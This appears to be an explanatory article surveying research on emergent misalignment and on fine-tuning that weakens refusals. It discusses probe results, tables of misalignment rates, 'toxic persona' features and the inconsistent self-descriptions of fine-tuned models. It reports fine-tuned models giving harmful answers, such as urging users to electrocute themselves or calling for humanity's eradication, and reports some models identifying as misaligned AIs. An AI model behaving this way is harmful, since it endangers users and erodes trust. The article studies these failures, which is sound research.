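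Cao and colleagues then tested whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that makes this distinction from the model's activations, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last position before the reply, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others.

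Some loss at that position is normal. A probe for request length also got worse there, though its decline followed the loss of refusals less closely. A probe can also show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Still, the results are evidence against simple forgetting. The models seem to detect that a request is harmful but fail to turn that into a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, which would also account for how easily safety can return.

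The failure may occur mainly in the first words of the reply. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), deliberately harmful fine-tuning of five models lowered the probability that a reply opened with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

This is lost restraint, and with harmless data it is also an accident, because nobody picked the examples to weaken refusals.

### Harmful answers to innocent questions

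In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. Afterward, GPT-4o sometimes gave harmful answers that had nothing to do with programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves or calling for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*.

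In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) cites rates of misbehavior in fine-tuned models of 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. The 20% rate therefore overstates how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Two controls suggested that the misalignment depended on both the insecure code and the apparent reason for providing it. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples asked for it for teaching purposes. The second control is more striking because only the request changed and the replies were identical.

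A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and about 50 or higher for coherence. According to *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the coherence threshold excludes gibberish and refusals. But a confused or rambling answer can still score near 50, so the filter doesn't guarantee that the model is competent.

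Later replications support the secure-code control better than the teaching control. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the code experiment in four model families and scored the answers for alignment:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
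| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the four models scored detectably lower on MMLU after training on insecure code. Nadaf could not reproduce the difference between training on insecure code and training on the same code presented as teaching material in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

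Small differences like these are hard to interpret. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different cutoffs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and similar subjects, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few percent may therefore come from unusual training data of any kind.

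### Coherence measured alongside harm

Fine-tuning on bad advice usually has a stronger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code. After training on reckless advice in one domain, Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Its average coherence score was 85.9, so most of its text was evidently readable.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior they calculated:

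shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 20% to 40%, the shift is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The table shows the average shift and the changes in three other measures, in percentage points.

| Model | Shift in bad behavior | Ability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
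| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The small changes in refusals suggest that broad misbehavior isn't just a loss of refusal. Training on good answers to the same prompts produced almost no shift, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it. But most of these models also became less coherent. The shift is measured only on coherent answers, which can make a failing model look more purposeful than it is. If 50 of 100 answers are incoherent and 10 of the rest are harmful, the harmful rate is 20% of coherent answers but only 10% of all answers.

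The shift also includes false statements and excessive agreement with the user, which may come from lost knowledge. Ministral lost ability as well as alignment, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Llama-3.3-70B is a better example of coherent misbehavior because it lost little ability.

Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect that its unusual design limited the effect of LoRA, which reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Its result is therefore only weak evidence that newer models resist emergent misalignment.

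### Trained changes and random changes

Researchers do not appear to have tested, in published work on emergent misalignment, whether random weight changes as large as those made by fine-tuning also make a model broadly harmful. They could measure how much fine-tuning changed each layer, add random changes of the same size to the original model, and ask the fine-tuned and randomly changed models the same innocent questions. If the randomly changed model were equally harmful, accidental damage would look much more dangerous. If it stayed harmless or wrote gibberish, the direction of the change would matter more than its size.

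Nadaf made a similar comparison by changing a model's activations. The study first compared the model's activations, before any fine-tuning, under instructions that described the speaker as reckless or as cautious. Pushing the original model's activations toward recklessness made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while at least 98% remained coherent. A push of the same size in a random direction produced no misaligned answers. An even stronger push toward recklessness made many answers incoherent.

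This is good evidence that direction matters, though Nadaf used only one model and one random draw. Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 random vectors and found that some did make models comply with harmful requests. The two results are consistent if a random push can disrupt refusal fairly easily but rarely produces harmful answers to innocent questions.

Fine-tuning also seems to move a model's weights in a consistent direction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights during fine-tuning on harmless data and found that refusals weakened as the weights drifted steadily along directions linked to harmful behavior. Random noise does not tend to build up along one direction.

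It is also unclear whether emergent misalignment would survive random noise in the weights. The closest test used a model that fine-tuning had made less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on school mathematics with some harmful examples mixed in, then added noise. They did not match the noise to the size of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The model gave fewer harmful answers, but its accuracy at mathematics also fell, from about 16% to 0.7% with the strongest noise. The noise might have restored some refusals or made the model unable to help, and the harmfulness score doesn't distinguish the two.

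A chosen perturbation worked much better. It reduced harmful answers from 44.3% to 20.1% without lowering accuracy on the mathematics problems.

### A learned character or a loss of restraint

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning shifts the model toward a character it learned in pretraining. Web text contains many villains and reckless advisers as well as helpful experts. If the assistant in the fine-tuning examples keeps giving bad advice, the weights may change to favor a character who would behave badly in other situations too.

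Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a program to break GPT-4o's activations into *features*, directions that often correspond to recognizable concepts. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was more active in versions of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had made misaligned. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models trained to give bad answers.

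Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf also blocked the reckless direction throughout fine-tuning, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model no longer learned to give the bad advice in its training examples, so the block may have prevented that learning rather than kept it from generalizing to other behavior. Blocking the direction after training removed only about a third of the misalignment.

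The rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training and lets the pretrained model's behavior return. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The pretrained and misaligned versions gave similar probabilities to a passage in which an AI wishes it could kill people, while the ordinary chat version gave it a much lower probability. Weakened safety training would explain this similarity, but it could also arise if both versions were more likely to write in the voice of a bad character.

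An experiment by Wang and colleagues is evidence that loss of restraint is not the whole explanation. They took a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training and fine-tuned it on bad advice. Before the fine-tuning, it gave some harmful answers in a few narrow areas. Afterward, it was broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version after the same training. The fine-tuning could not have removed trained refusals, because the model had none, but it could have weakened the model's earlier training to act as a helpful assistant.

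Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model switches character at all. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the training examples. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer, which probably made the correlation look stronger, but many other layers also showed the correlation.

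The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. The direction linked to misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, but the direction in a model trained on insecure code was nearly unrelated to these. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that reply length strongly affected how quickly good examples appeared to reverse the damage.

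Character-like features clearly influence the behavior, but the change is uneven, depends on the training examples and does not resemble a complete switch to a single villainous character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried other training schedules, but none of the strong runs produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and misbehaved less elsewhere. Training may therefore produce broad misbehavior more easily than misbehavior confined to one subject.

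### A stable end or a shared tone

Harmful answers to innocent questions are evidence of a changed goal only if the answers all serve the same goal, and these fine-tuned models often don't even describe themselves consistently.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on six narrow data sets. They then showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always picked the aligned one. Yet for 92% of the test questions, the legal-advice version gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries, about the same rate as the versions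 that picked the misaligned AI.

Graham and colleagues asked a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code 20 times to describe itself, and its answers described five incompatible identities. When asked another question, it sometimes presented itself as a tool for making malware and sometimes as a specialist in romance stories. The model's score on a school mathematics test had also fallen by 16 percentage points, so some of the inconsistency may be incompetence. The researchers trained two other models to give politically slanted economics answers, and mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored those models' consistency.

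Costa and Vicente asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing assigned characters. A score for how consistently the models repeated their answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code. But it fell by 60% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning in general caused much of the instability.

Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with the same share of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions often differed in which bad behaviors had increased. For example, one might deceive more while another discriminated more. This is a further reason to doubt that the models share a common aim.

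Most of these models therefore look more like collections of bad habits with a shared tone than agents pursuing a goal. The model trained on risky financial advice is the best candidate for something more stable, because its description of itself matched its behavior and it recognized 99% of its own most harmful answers. But a model can agree that it is misaligned without having a plan. A better test would put this model in charge of a simulated savings account and vary the market and the available investments. If it had a stable aim, it should adapt its choices to keep producing the same result, whereas a model that had only learned to prefer risk would lose money in some markets and make it in others.
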